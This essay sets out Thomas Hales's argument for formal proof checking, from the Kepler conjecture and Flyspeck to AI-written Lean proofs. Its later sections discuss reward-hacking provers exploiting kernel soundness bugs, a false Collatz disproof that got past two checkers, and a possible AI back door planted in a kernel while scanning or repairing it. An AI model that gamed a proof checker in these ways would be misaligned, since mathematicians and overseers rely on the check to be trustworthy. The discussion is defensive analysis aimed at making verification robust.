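# Thomas Hales's case for formal verification as the basis for trusting machine reasoning

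## The proof that referees could not certify, and what a formal proof is

Formal verification, in mathematics, means having a computer check each step of a proof against the axioms and the rules of logic. Thomas Hales, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, is one of its best-known advocates. He holds that when a proof is very long, or when a computer produced much of it, confidence should rest on a small checking program that anyone can inspect rather than on human referees. His argument applies more widely now than when he first made it, because AI systems write more proofs than any panel of referees could read. Hales came to this view through the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. He and his graduate student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. The referees of a leading journal worked on it for years and could not certify it.

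### The proof of 1998

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The balls in that pyramid occupy π/√18 of the volume, about 74 percent. Infinitely many other arrangements are equally dense, so the conjecture is only that none is denser.

A packing contains infinitely many balls, and no computer can try all their positions. Hales and Ferguson therefore began by dividing space into pieces adapted to the packing, which reduced the question to one about a single ball and the neighbours around it. The rest of the proof shows that no such cluster can exceed Kepler's density. Hales (2022), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, reports that the full proof consists of 300 pages of text and three computer programs.

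One program listed every pattern that a counterexample could have. A cluster that beat Kepler's density would give rise to a planar graph, a network drawn without crossings, in which points stand for balls and lines join close neighbours. The text of the proof showed that any such graph must meet a long list of conditions, and Hales called the graphs that meet them "tame". The program therefore searched for every tame graph. Szpiro (2006), in *Proving the Proof*, puts the number of candidates at 5,000.

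A pattern drawn on paper may be impossible in space, where balls cannot overlap. Hales used linear programming to rule the patterns out. This is a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints, which are limits on weighted sums of the variables. The true geometric constraints are not linear, so he replaced them with looser ones that are, and the computer showed that even these had no solution. This took about 100,000 linear programs, according to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009).

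The remaining program proved nonlinear inequalities, which the other parts of the argument depend on. Most have at most six variables, because six edge lengths fix the shape of a tetrahedron. The program used interval arithmetic, replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound so that rounding could never make a false inequality look true. When the bounds were too loose to show whether an inequality held, the program split the region in two and tried again on each half.

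Hales and Ferguson wrote separate versions of this code, partly to catch each other's bugs. Hales's programs had more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson's had 137,000 lines of C. The four-colour theorem was the most famous result proved by computer before this one, and Hales and colleagues cite a proof of it that needed fewer than 3,000 lines.

### Twelve referees

Hales had reason to want a quick verdict, because the problem had a history of false claims. Buckminster Fuller, the creator of the geodesic dome, had claimed a proof that had no credibility. In 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang of the University of California, Berkeley, announced one that drew wide publicity. According to Jeffrey Lagarias, who edited Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011), reviewers for the *Annals of Mathematics* found difficulties in Hsiang's paper, and Hsiang published a revised version elsewhere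 in 1993. Hales answered with explicit counterexamples, and by his account the dispute made the field "toxic" for some years.

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, asked Hales to submit the new proof and assigned it to a dozen referees (most journals use one to three). Gábor Fejes Tóth, a mathematician in Budapest, led them. According to Szpiro, they could not inspect all the code with its inputs and outputs, which filled three gigabytes. They ran consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the logic behind the programs. They did much of this in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University.

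Every claim that the seminar tested turned out to be essentially correct, but the proof was hard to certify because it contained so many claims with so little connecting them. A reader of an ordinary proof can often sense that a step must be right because it fits the steps around it, which isn't possible with a mass of separate inequalities. Plus Magazine reported a comparison that likened Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to *War and Peace* and Hales's proof to a telephone directory.

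According to Szpiro, Fejes Tóth reported in July 2002 that he and his colleagues were 99 percent certain that the proof was sound. They had nothing from which to calculate that figure, so it expresses how strongly they believed the proof. MacPherson's letter to Hales was bleaker. In the passage Hales quotes in *Formal Proof* (2008), MacPherson wrote that the referees "have not been able to certify the correctness of the proof" and never will, because they have run out of energy.

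It is unclear how much this episode counts against human refereeing in general. In his letter, MacPherson also suggested that a clearer manuscript might have led to a definite answer. The submission consisted of several papers whose notation did not quite agree, and when MacPherson asked for a revision, Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it. So the failure was partly due to the manuscript. But better editing would have done little to help the referees check nearly 190,000 lines of code. The referees also missed an incomplete argument in the text, which Hales and colleagues found and repaired when they later rewrote the text for checking by machine.

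The *Annals* printed an abridged version in 2005. The full proof appeared in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. Around the same time, the *Annals* editors adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs that is still on the journal's *Editorial Board* page. Under it, referees check the human part of a proof in the traditional way, but the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line". Referees instead examine the authors' precautions: interval arithmetic against rounding errors, readable code and consistency checks against programming errors, and repeated calculation against machine faults.

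Hales and Ferguson had taken most of these sensible precautions, but the precautions only give reason to think that a program is probably right, and Hales wanted more. As far as he knew, the referees had never examined his code carefully, and he thought that mathematics could be no more reliable than the process that controls its quality. In January 2003, with the paper still unpublished, he announced Flyspeck, a project to give a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. He and a large group of collaborators completed the project in 2014. Hales has since described his motive as frustration and "an effort to bypass the referees", along with a broader belief that mathematics would come to depend on computers and formal proof.

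### Formal proofs and the kernel

In a formal proof, every step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic, so a program can check it. Ordinary proofs skip routine steps, appeal to pictures and assume a great deal of shared background. Even 1 + 1 = 2 takes several steps to prove formally. One defines 1 as the successor of 0 and 2 as the successor of 1, then applies the definition of addition twice: 1 + 1 is 1 plus the successor of 0, which is the successor of 1 + 0, which is the successor of 1, which is 2. A calculator gives the same answer but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show how the answer follows from the definitions.

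A formal proof of a serious theorem has far too many such steps for anyone to write by hand. The Bourbaki group of mathematicians called writing out mathematics in this way "absolutely unrealizable". Proof assistants made it feasible. These are software tools, such as HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, in which people or other programs write and check statements and formal proofs. The user describes the proof at a fairly high level and the software generates the small steps. It also keeps a library of earlier theorems, so nobody has to start again from the axioms.

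HOL Light, the system in which Hales did most of his work, has three mathematical axioms. Roughly, they are that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input, that an infinite collection exists, and that one can choose an object with a given property whenever such an object exists. The system also has ten rules of inference. One is that if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. Another is that if p is a theorem and p is equivalent to q, then q is a theorem.

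The software's kernel contains the axioms and rules, and it alone determines whether a proof is accepted. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, Hales (2013) reports that the kernel of HOL Light has just 430 lines of code. He traces the idea of a small kernel to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who proposed that a program short enough for a person to check by hand should be able to check everything a proof assistant produces.

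A short kernel would be of little use if the rest of the software could get around it. In *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) describe a design that prevents this, the "LCF approach", named after a proof checker that the computer scientist Robin Milner developed in 1972. It relies on types, the labels a programming language uses to keep different kinds of data apart. Types prevent a programmer from adding a number to a list, for instance. In an LCF system, "theorem" is its own type, and only the functions in the kernel can make an object of that type.

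Suppose a user wants to prove q. A program outside the kernel searches for a proof. It may search blindly, follow a heuristic or use a neural network, and it may be full of bugs. To derive q from p, it must call the kernel's rule with two existing theorems, one that p holds and one that p is equivalent to q. If the kernel finds that they fit the rule, it returns a new object of type theorem, which later steps can use. Otherwise the call fails and no theorem is created. The outside program has no other way to create one, since typing out the formula q produces only a formula. A mistake in the search can therefore waste time or leave a proof unfinished, but it cannot make a false statement a theorem.

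This is why the check does not depend on where a proof came from, and why Hales could invite any user to add automation to the system without first vetting their code. We need to trust only the kernel and whatever it runs on.

The kernel must be sound, which means that it accepts a statement only if the statement follows from the axioms. Soundness can fail in the logic or in the program. There is strong reason to trust the logic of HOL Light, because a contradiction in it would imply a contradiction in standard set theory, on which most of mathematics already rests. The program could still have a soundness bug, a flaw that lets it accept a proof of something false. Hales estimates that commercial software ships with about one undetected bug per hundred lines, and at that rate even a kernel of 430 lines would contain about four. The argument for a small kernel is that experts can read all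 of it many times, which nobody could do with the programs of 1998.

A proof assistant also separates a theorem from its proof. The formal statement is the theorem as written in the system's language, together with the definitions it uses. For the Kepler conjecture, let every ball have radius 1 and let V be the set of their centres, so that any two points of V are at least 2 apart. The formal statement is that for every such V there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of points of V within distance r of the origin is at most

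πr³/√18 + cr².

Density is easy to derive from this formula, though it does not appear there explicitly. A ball of radius 1 has volume 4π/3 and a spherical container of radius r has volume 4πr³/3, so the number of balls divided by r³ is the share of the container they fill, apart from a small error due to balls that stick out at the edge. Dividing the bound by r³ shows that this share is at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as the container grows. Someone who trusts the kernel can accept the result without reading the proof, however long it is. A person still has to read the formal statement, because the kernel cannot check whether it expresses what Kepler meant.

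### Certificates

Carrying out every operation of a long computer search as a logical inference is extremely slow and often unnecessary. The search can instead use any method that produces a proof certificate, a record from which a simple program can confirm the result without repeating the search.

Linear programming gives a small example. Suppose that x + 2y is at most 4 and 3x + y is at most 6. How large can x + y be? A solver might search for the answer by some elaborate procedure and return the bound 14/5 with two multipliers, 2/5 and 1/5. To check the bound, multiply the first inequality by 2/5 and the second by 1/5:

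(2/5)x + (4/5)y ≤ 8/5

(3/5)x + (1/5)y ≤ 6/5

Adding the two lines gives x + y ≤ 14/5. The two multipliers are the certificate. Anyone can check the sum without knowing how the solver found the multipliers, and the solver's code need not be correct or even available. If the solver had returned the multipliers in the wrong order, the left-hand sides would have added to (7/5)x + (4/5)y, and the check would have failed.

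The same device can show that a set of constraints has no solution, which is what Hales needed for his graphs. If we add to the example the constraint that x + y is at least 3, no x and y can meet all three constraints, because the multipliers prove that x + y is at most 14/5. In the Kepler proof, the constraints describe a hypothetical cluster of balls, and a contradiction of this kind rules out that cluster.

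Certificates exist well beyond linear problems. Hales and colleagues give one for the familiar fact that if ax² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution x, then b² is at least 4ac. An external solver finds the identity

b² − 4ac = (2ax + b)² − 4a(ax² + bx + c).

The last term is zero because x solves the equation, and a square is never negative, so the left-hand side cannot be negative. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the identity, though finding it takes some ingenuity or a good search program.

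Hales describes a general procedure in which an unverified algorithm produces a certificate and the proof assistant then uses it to confirm the result. In an LCF system, the kernel checks this confirmation like any other argument, and the result is a theorem. The procedure does not suit every computation. A few multipliers cannot show that a list of tame graphs is complete, so for that part of the Kepler proof Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow used Isabelle to prove formally that the program generating the list was correct.

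## Hales's argument, its test on the Kepler conjecture, and the cost

Hales has made his case for formal proof in several texts, written for different readers over almost twenty years. Together they form a five-step argument.

1. Referees cannot vouch for very long proofs or very large computations. In *Formal Proof*, Hales takes the example of Frederick Almgren's "Big Paper" on higher-dimensional soap films, a preprint of 1,728 pages. He wonders how he could trust it enough to cite it, since he would count himself lucky to work through it in a year. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, Hales lists errors that experts overlooked. In 1848 Jakob Steiner counted 7,776 conics (curves such as ellipses and parabolas) tangent to five given ones, when there are only 3,264. A table of knots from 1885 contained duplicates that nobody noticed until 1974. Hales thinks calculations and enumerations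 are especially prone to error, and the Kepler proof depends heavily on both.

2. A computer can check a formal proof mechanically, and the routine parts are fast. Each time HOL Light starts, it proves the basic theorems of mathematics again from the axioms, up to the fundamental theorem of calculus. In 2008 this took about two minutes on a laptop.

3. We then need to trust only a few things: the logic, the kernel, the hardware and other software that the kernel runs on, and the formal statement. Hales doesn't claim that these are perfect. In the 2013 essay he considers a 77-hour computation that used 64 gigabytes of memory, and calculates that stray particles, such as those from cosmic rays, would corrupt the memory about 40 times. (Mathematicians repeated that computation about five times and got identical results.) Proof assistants are slow, which gives such errors more time to occur.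 He concludes that no method of verification, by hand or by machine, is completely reliable.

4. The kernel is small and all users of the system share it, so scrutiny of it accumulates. A referee's report serves one paper, whereas the same few hundred lines of HOL Light check both number theory and chip designs. Logicians have studied those lines, and John Harrison, who developed HOL Light, used the system to verify its own kernel. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison gave two proofs. In one, the standard system proves that a weaker version is sound. In the other, a stronger version proves that the standard system is sound.

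5. The check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. In his retrospective on Flyspeck, Hales writes that a formal proof of a lemma advances the project "no matter where, how, or by whom it is produced". Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, welcomes AI as an author. He describes autoformalization, in which AI reads a paper and writes the formal proof, as a dream that many in the field had held for years.

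In the official account of Flyspeck, Hales and colleagues write that a proof assistant "largely cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process". An auditor instead runs the proof, checks that nobody has added an axiom, and reads the definitions to see whether the final theorem means what mathematicians take it to mean. The auditor also looks for tampering in the software, including the way it displays formulas. Mark Adams, who audited Flyspeck, recommends assuming malice instead of arguing that an innocent error is improbable. Only a small part of this work needs an expert in the subject, and any trained user of the proof assistant can do the rest. Hales's argument concerns only correctness, so a journal would still need someone to judge whether a result is worth publishing.

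### How much more reliable?

Hales and colleagues state that a formal proof in HOL Light is "more reliable by orders of magnitude" than a proof published after ordinary peer review, but they give no figures. Hales had made the same claim in 2008 with some evidence. By his account, users had found about three to five bugs in each of the leading proof assistants over 15 to 20 years, and he knew of only one proof retracted because of such a bug. In 1995 a memory error led to a false claim that a program called REVEAL had settled the Robbins conjecture, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra. Hales did not count REVEAL among the leading systems.

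These are counts of known failures. An error rate would also require the number of proofs checked, and a comparison would require the same figures for journals. Nobody seems to have measured this. For journals, Hales mostly offers examples, along with a remark by Ralph Boas, a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that proofs are wrong "half the time". The lack of retractions is weak evidence too. Hales's 2008 article lists twelve formal proofs, nearly all of theorems that mathematicians had long accepted. If a bug had let through a faulty proof of one of these, the theorem would still have been true, and nobody would have had reason to retract it.

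Hales's better argument is that a formal proof starts from an ordinary one and then undergoes strictly more checking. During the Flyspeck project, the team corrected hundreds of small errors in the proof and found a bug in the program that listed the tame graphs. The bug had done no harm in 1998, but it caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two graphs. This is good evidence that formalization catches errors that refereeing misses. But it comes from one unusually difficult proof, so we can't use it to determine whether the difference is a factor of ten or a thousand.

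Hales also argues that moving a proof from one proof assistant to another makes error much less likely. If each system has probability p of accepting a certain faulty proof, and their failures are independent, n systems will all accept it with probability pⁿ. Two systems that each fail once in a thousand times would fail together once in a million. But the failures may not be independent. Hales retells Richard Feynman's story of two teams of physicists who spent two years calculating a property of the electron and got the same answer, which experiment then contradicted. The cause was an arithmetic error, and the two calculations had been less independent than people believed.

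### Flyspeck as the test

In 2008 Hales predicted that Flyspeck might take as many as twenty work-years, and he later estimated that it had taken twenty. The proof is about 500,000 lines long. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi wrote most of it.

Much of the work went into changing the proof. As Hales made the 1998 argument more explicit, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a simpler way of dividing space around the balls. Hales adopted it, which shortened the text but required longer computations. Flyspeck therefore verified a new version of the proof, and Hales and his colleagues say they cannot vouch for the original text or its programs.

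The central result in HOL Light is that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. Its proof covers the text and the linear programs. The team proved the two conditions separately.

The linear programs show how certificates worked in practice. For about half of the tame graphs one linear program was too loose to rule the graph out, so the software split the problem into cases, which brought the total to 43,078. Numbers such as √2 and π also had to be replaced by decimals without ruling out any real solution. In an example from the official account, x is at least 5, y is at least 0, and

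x − √2·y ≤ π

x + y ≤ √35.

Rounding in the safe direction gives

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15

x + y ≤ 6.

An outside solver then supplies the multipliers 0.704 and 1. Multiplying the first line by 0.704 and adding the second gives 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176. Since y is not negative, x must be less than 4.83, which contradicts the requirement that x be at least 5. Solvers tend to leave small remainders such as 0.00032y because they work with rounded numbers, so other software adjusted the multipliers until every variable cancelled exactly. HOL Light then only had to add the inequalities, and it could check all 43,078 linear programs in about 15 hours.

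Verifying the nearly one thousand nonlinear inequalities took much more computing time. An unverified search could work out in advance how to divide each region, but HOL Light still had to do the arithmetic on every piece by logical inference, without using the processor's own floating-point operations. Hales's ordinary code took about 10 hours, while the formal version took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud in the summer of 2014.

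Hales calls the transfer of the tame graph theorem from Isabelle to HOL Light "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". Bauer and Nipkow had proved in Isabelle that the list of tame graphs was complete, but the team had no tool that could carry their proof into HOL Light. Someone therefore translated the statement of the theorem by hand, and HOL Light accepted it as an unproved postulate. The kernel would not detect a mistake in the translation, because it checks only what follows from the postulate. The official account also calls this the project's greatest vulnerability, but adds that the translation was rote and required no mathematical reasoning.

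Hales and others have tried to end the proof's reliance on his hand translation of the Isabelle definitions into HOL Light. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk automatically translated the definitions into the programming language that HOL Light uses, and Harrison turned the result into HOL Light definitions. As of Hales's 2022 retrospective, someone still had to check that these matched the hand translation. Experiments by Alexey Solovyev, who had verified the inequalities, suggested that HOL Light could prove the theorem without Isabelle in about 3,000 hours.

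Flyspeck also relied on code beyond the 430 lines of HOL Light's kernel. The search for tame graphs passes through about two billion graphs, too many to handle by logical inference, so Isabelle turns the definitions into an ordinary program, runs it and accepts the answer. The team proved the inequalities in many separate HOL Light sessions and combined them using a modified version of HOL Light, which accepts a theorem from another session if a digital fingerprint of the theorem and all its definitions matches. These additions weaken the claim that people need to trust only a small kernel, but they are far easier to audit than the 1998 programs because each does a limited and well-described job.

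Other people have repeated the checks. A second run of the inequalities at Radboud University in October 2014 took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results. According to Hales, the Flyspeck team, the computer scientist Josef Urban and an anonymous referee have each checked every part of the project, making at least three groups. Adams also exported the main part of the proof, step by step, to HOL Zero, a related system designed to be especially trustworthy, and it passed there too. Hales and colleagues say that this "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof". Their claim is fair for the part he exported, but the exported theorem assumes the results of all three computations. The reruns guard against hardware faults in those computations, but they would repeat any mistake in the software or in the hand translation.

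### The cost objection

A critic who accepts all of this can still object that hardly anyone has the time or money for formalization, and Hales's own figures support that objection. In 2008 he estimated that formalizing one page of textbook mathematics took a week of work, or $150 at outsourced wages. At that rate, the 100,000 pages of core mathematics he hoped to see formalized would take about 2,000 work-years. Research proofs can take longer. At twenty work-years, the Kepler proof, with its 300 pages and three programs, comes to more than three weeks a page. In 2013 Hales cited a prediction that formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem alone would take about fifty years.

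The delay matters as much as the labour. Flyspeck finished sixteen years after Hales and Ferguson announced their proof and eight years after the full proof appeared in print, too late to help the editors decide whether to publish. If most formal proofs took that long, mathematicians would still have to rely on referees in the meantime. A finished formal proof also needs upkeep. When Harrison later changed how HOL Light's library handles limits, the Flyspeck proofs had to be updated.

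Hales largely conceded the point. In 2008 he wrote that formalization would remain "an art rather than a science" as long as it depended on human labour, and in 2013 he called the need to reduce skilled labour the most pressing concern. Until recently, then, his argument was practical only for a few proofs important enough to justify years of work.

### What autoformalization changed

In his 2026 post, Hales says that autoformalization became "a practical reality" that year. His first example is from September 2025, when the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how often primes occur. He calls this a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. In January 2026 Urban reported that two weeks' work had produced 130,000 lines of formal topology, covering large parts of a standard textbook. In March Math Inc. formalized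 the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, which is related to the Kepler conjecture. The formal proof was at first about 500,000 lines, as long as Flyspeck, and pruning cut it to about 200,000. In May a group at Meta formalized a large part of 26 textbooks.

On September 4 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running its Claude model took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main library for Lean. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities, but contributed no mathematics. The agents built on human work, including Mathlib and files from a project that Kevin Buzzard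 leads at Imperial College London. Buzzard's project is funded from 2024 to 2029 and did not aim to finish the whole proof in that time.

The agents could work in parallel because a shared platform tracked which statements depended on which. An agent could prove a theorem while the results it relied on were still open. "Proved" on the platform therefore meant only that a theorem followed from those other statements, much like the conditional theorem in Flyspeck. But Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the team then built all 29,511 theorems as a single project, using only Lean's three standard axioms. One outside tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. An independent checker, nanoda, run with small published changes for speed, also accepted every part. The Fermat proof thus has no step like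 the hand translation in Flyspeck.

This is a strong reply to the cost objection, though the two projects aren't quite comparable. Claude followed a polished exposition of a proof that mathematicians had studied for thirty years, while Hales's team was repairing a new proof as it went. New results can now come with formal proofs too. On September 8, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, and it published a Lean proof at the same time. Some projects also don't need the resources of a large company. In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

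Rechecking a very large proof still takes a lot of computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own machine, he quickly ran out of memory. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he recounts telling Anthropic, whose work he was checking, that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. Anthropic says a full build on a machine that size takes 5 hours and 52 minutes. That is about 560 core-hours, much less than the 5,000 that Flyspeck's inequalities took, so the main obstacle is memory. Hales and colleagues had invited readers to check their main theorem on their own computers, which took about five hours. Few readers could do the same for the Fermat proof.

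Upkeep has grown with the size of the proofs. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files duplicate material elsewhere in the project. One update of Lean and Mathlib required individual repairs to 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files. AI can presumably do many of these repairs, but moving the useful parts of the proofs into Mathlib would need human reviewers. Mathlib already had more than 2,600 proposed changes open in mid-2026.

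## Can a small kernel be trusted with proofs written by AI?

If a check does not depend on who wrote the proof, it should work for proofs written by AI. Nobody can inspect a large model's reasoning as closely as Hales's team inspected its own text, but nobody has to when the model searches for a formal proof and the kernel verifies it. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used two AI provers to verify cryptographic code. They write that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, calls the soundness of its kernel "AI safety infrastructure".

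All this assumes that the kernel is as reliable at checking an AI's proofs as it was at checking the Flyspeck team's. Hales and his colleagues made honest mistakes, and an honest mistake produces a false theorem only if it happens to trigger a bug in the kernel, which is unlikely. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely, because developers train the model by rewarding success. If success means that the checker accepts a proof, a false proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a correct one. De Moura quotes a warning from Tao that reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors".

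There is little sign of such cheating in Lean so far. In December 2025, Rute (2025) wrote on the Lean community's chat forum that AI had rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look good, though it might do so more often. A year later, Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reported in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Lean did, however, have bugs that such an agent could have exploited.

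### The theory and the program

In an October 2026 post, Hales asks whether Lean is reliable, and he begins with the logic. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set is a member of itself exactly when it is not, which is a contradiction. Ernst Zermelo avoided the contradiction with axioms under which such a set cannot be formed, while Russell developed type theory, which makes the set's definition ungrammatical. Lean uses a modern type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions.

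For mathematicians who grew up with set theory, Hales cites Benjamin Werner's 1997 paper *Sets in Types, Types in Sets*. Werner translated standard set theory into the calculus of inductive constructions. He also translated one version of the calculus back into set theory, with the added assumption that certain very large infinities, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. The second translation bears on soundness because it would turn any contradiction in that version of the calculus into a contradiction in set theory with inaccessible cardinals. Set theorists have worked with those cardinals for decades without finding a contradiction. Mario Carneiro has since built a similar model for Lean's version of the calculus.

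A result of this kind shows that the rules are safe, but it cannot show that Lean's official kernel, a C++ program, applies them correctly. Hales worries about the program too. According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026) ("What is Terence Tao 'afraid' of?"), a report by Tencent's technology desk, he points out that people have already used AI to scan the kernel for bugs. How could anyone prove that the AI left no hidden flaw, or even a back door, while scanning or repairing it?

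### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust.

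De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False, the statement from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after his report.

The false proof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's official kernel and one in nanoda. Lean lets users define new types of object by listing the ways to build them, and one definition can use another. A tree, for instance, can be a node together with a list of smaller trees. The official kernel omitted a check on some of these nested definitions. Nanoda performed that check but lacked a different one. The nanoda bug was already known, and the copy that accepted the proof was a week out of date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

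De Moura stresses that the bug was in Lean's implementation, not its theory, so Werner's result would not have helped. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kumar found the bug and used it to publicize his company, which relies on a different checker. The AI was not deceiving its user. The post adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. The episode still shows that one person with AI assistance could get a false theorem past two checkers at once.

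It was one of several such bugs that summer. Lean's release notes of July 22, 2026 describe an earlier one, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found more. On August 24, de Moura published a second postmortem, about the search for soundness bugs. Lean's release notes of September 14 listed fixes for three more bugs that made it possible to prove False. Selsam had reported all three, using OpenAI's internal models. Two were in the kernel, and the third was in the runtime, the code that manages memory while the kernel runs.

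The release notes from July 22 to September 14 list eight soundness bugs. Each needs deliberately constructed input, so none is likely to affect an ordinary proof. But Hales's 2008 case for reliability rested partly on a count of only three to five bugs per leading system in 15 to 20 years. Finding eight in eight weeks suggests that the older count partly reflected how hard people had looked. The developers fixed all eight, so the kernel is safer than in June, but nobody knows how many bugs remain. This record doesn't fit either of the extreme reactions that Buzzard describes on Xena, that Lean code settles the matter or that it tells us little after a soundness bug.

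### How small is Lean's kernel?

Hales's argument relied on a kernel that experts could read many times, such as HOL Light's 430-line kernel. Slides from June also describe Lean's kernel as small (Lean, 2026), but it does far more than HOL Light's. It processes definitions of new types, including nested ones, and generates the rules for reasoning about them. It also calculates with large whole numbers, normally using an outside library called GMP. Since September, Lean has required a recent version of GMP because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

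In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), the creator of Isabelle, argues that most of what some proof assistants put in the kernel does not belong there. He borrows Russell's contrast between theft and honest toil to distinguish postulating what a system needs from deriving it from a few axioms. In HOL Light and its relatives, developers take the second approach. They define new types and recursive functions outside the kernel and prove from the axioms that the definitions behave as intended. The work is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot create a false theorem. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He writes that anyone whose main concern is soundness should use HOL Light, its relative HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness.

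The Collatz episode supports Hales's original argument on this point, because the bug was in a part of Lean's kernel that HOL Light's kernel does not have. But moving to HOL Light would be difficult in practice, because it would mean giving up Mathlib, with its nearly 300,000 theorems. Lean is also the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and AI companies have followed them.

### What a second checker adds

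Lean's design compensates by storing the whole proof as an object, which a user can export to a file and check with a different kernel. HOL Light does not need to keep the steps of a proof once its kernel has approved the theorem. Exporting also removes a danger posed by Lean source files, which can run programs while Lean processes them. A malicious file could tamper with the software around the kernel, but an exported proof is only data. Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. It runs the suspect code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine, and uses the export to confirm that the proof is valid and proves the intended statement.

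According to Lean's release notes of August 10, 2026, three of the five soundness bugs fixed by then could not affect Comparator. The other two could, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

Paulson doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. When he wrote on July 30, he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that the first kernel missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car that won't start when the first one breaks down. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contains a partial answer: nanoda caught all the kernel bugs that Selsam had found by then. However, those bugs came from a deliberate search, not from false proofs that anyone had put forward as real.

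The protection a second checker gives depends on how the faulty proofs arise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two checkers each accept one faulty proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both accept one in a million, but if one in ten of the faulty proofs that pass the first also passes the second, both accept one in 10,000.

These rates apply to faulty proofs that turn up by accident. Now suppose that an AI generates a million different faulty proofs and tries each on both checkers. Even if the failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

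1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

An AI that studied the checkers' code could need far fewer attempts to find a gap they share. The risk from accidental errors depends on how rare such gaps are. If a prover searches for them, the risk depends instead on whether any exist and how much effort it takes to find one.

In practice, checkers share flaws. Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of the three bugs fixed in September. A third checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because he had copied that part of its design from the official kernel. Nanoda and the official kernel failed on the Collatz proof because of unrelated flaws, but someone had constructed that single proof to exploit both flaws. A second checker is therefore worthwhile because it makes cheating harder, but multiplying the checkers' failure rates greatly exaggerates the benefit.

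### Kernels with proofs of their own

Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Carneiro had been working towards one for years. As *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains, Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so one can write a kernel in Lean and prove things about it there. But when the Collatz bug appeared, his proof did not yet cover definitions of new types, where the bug was.

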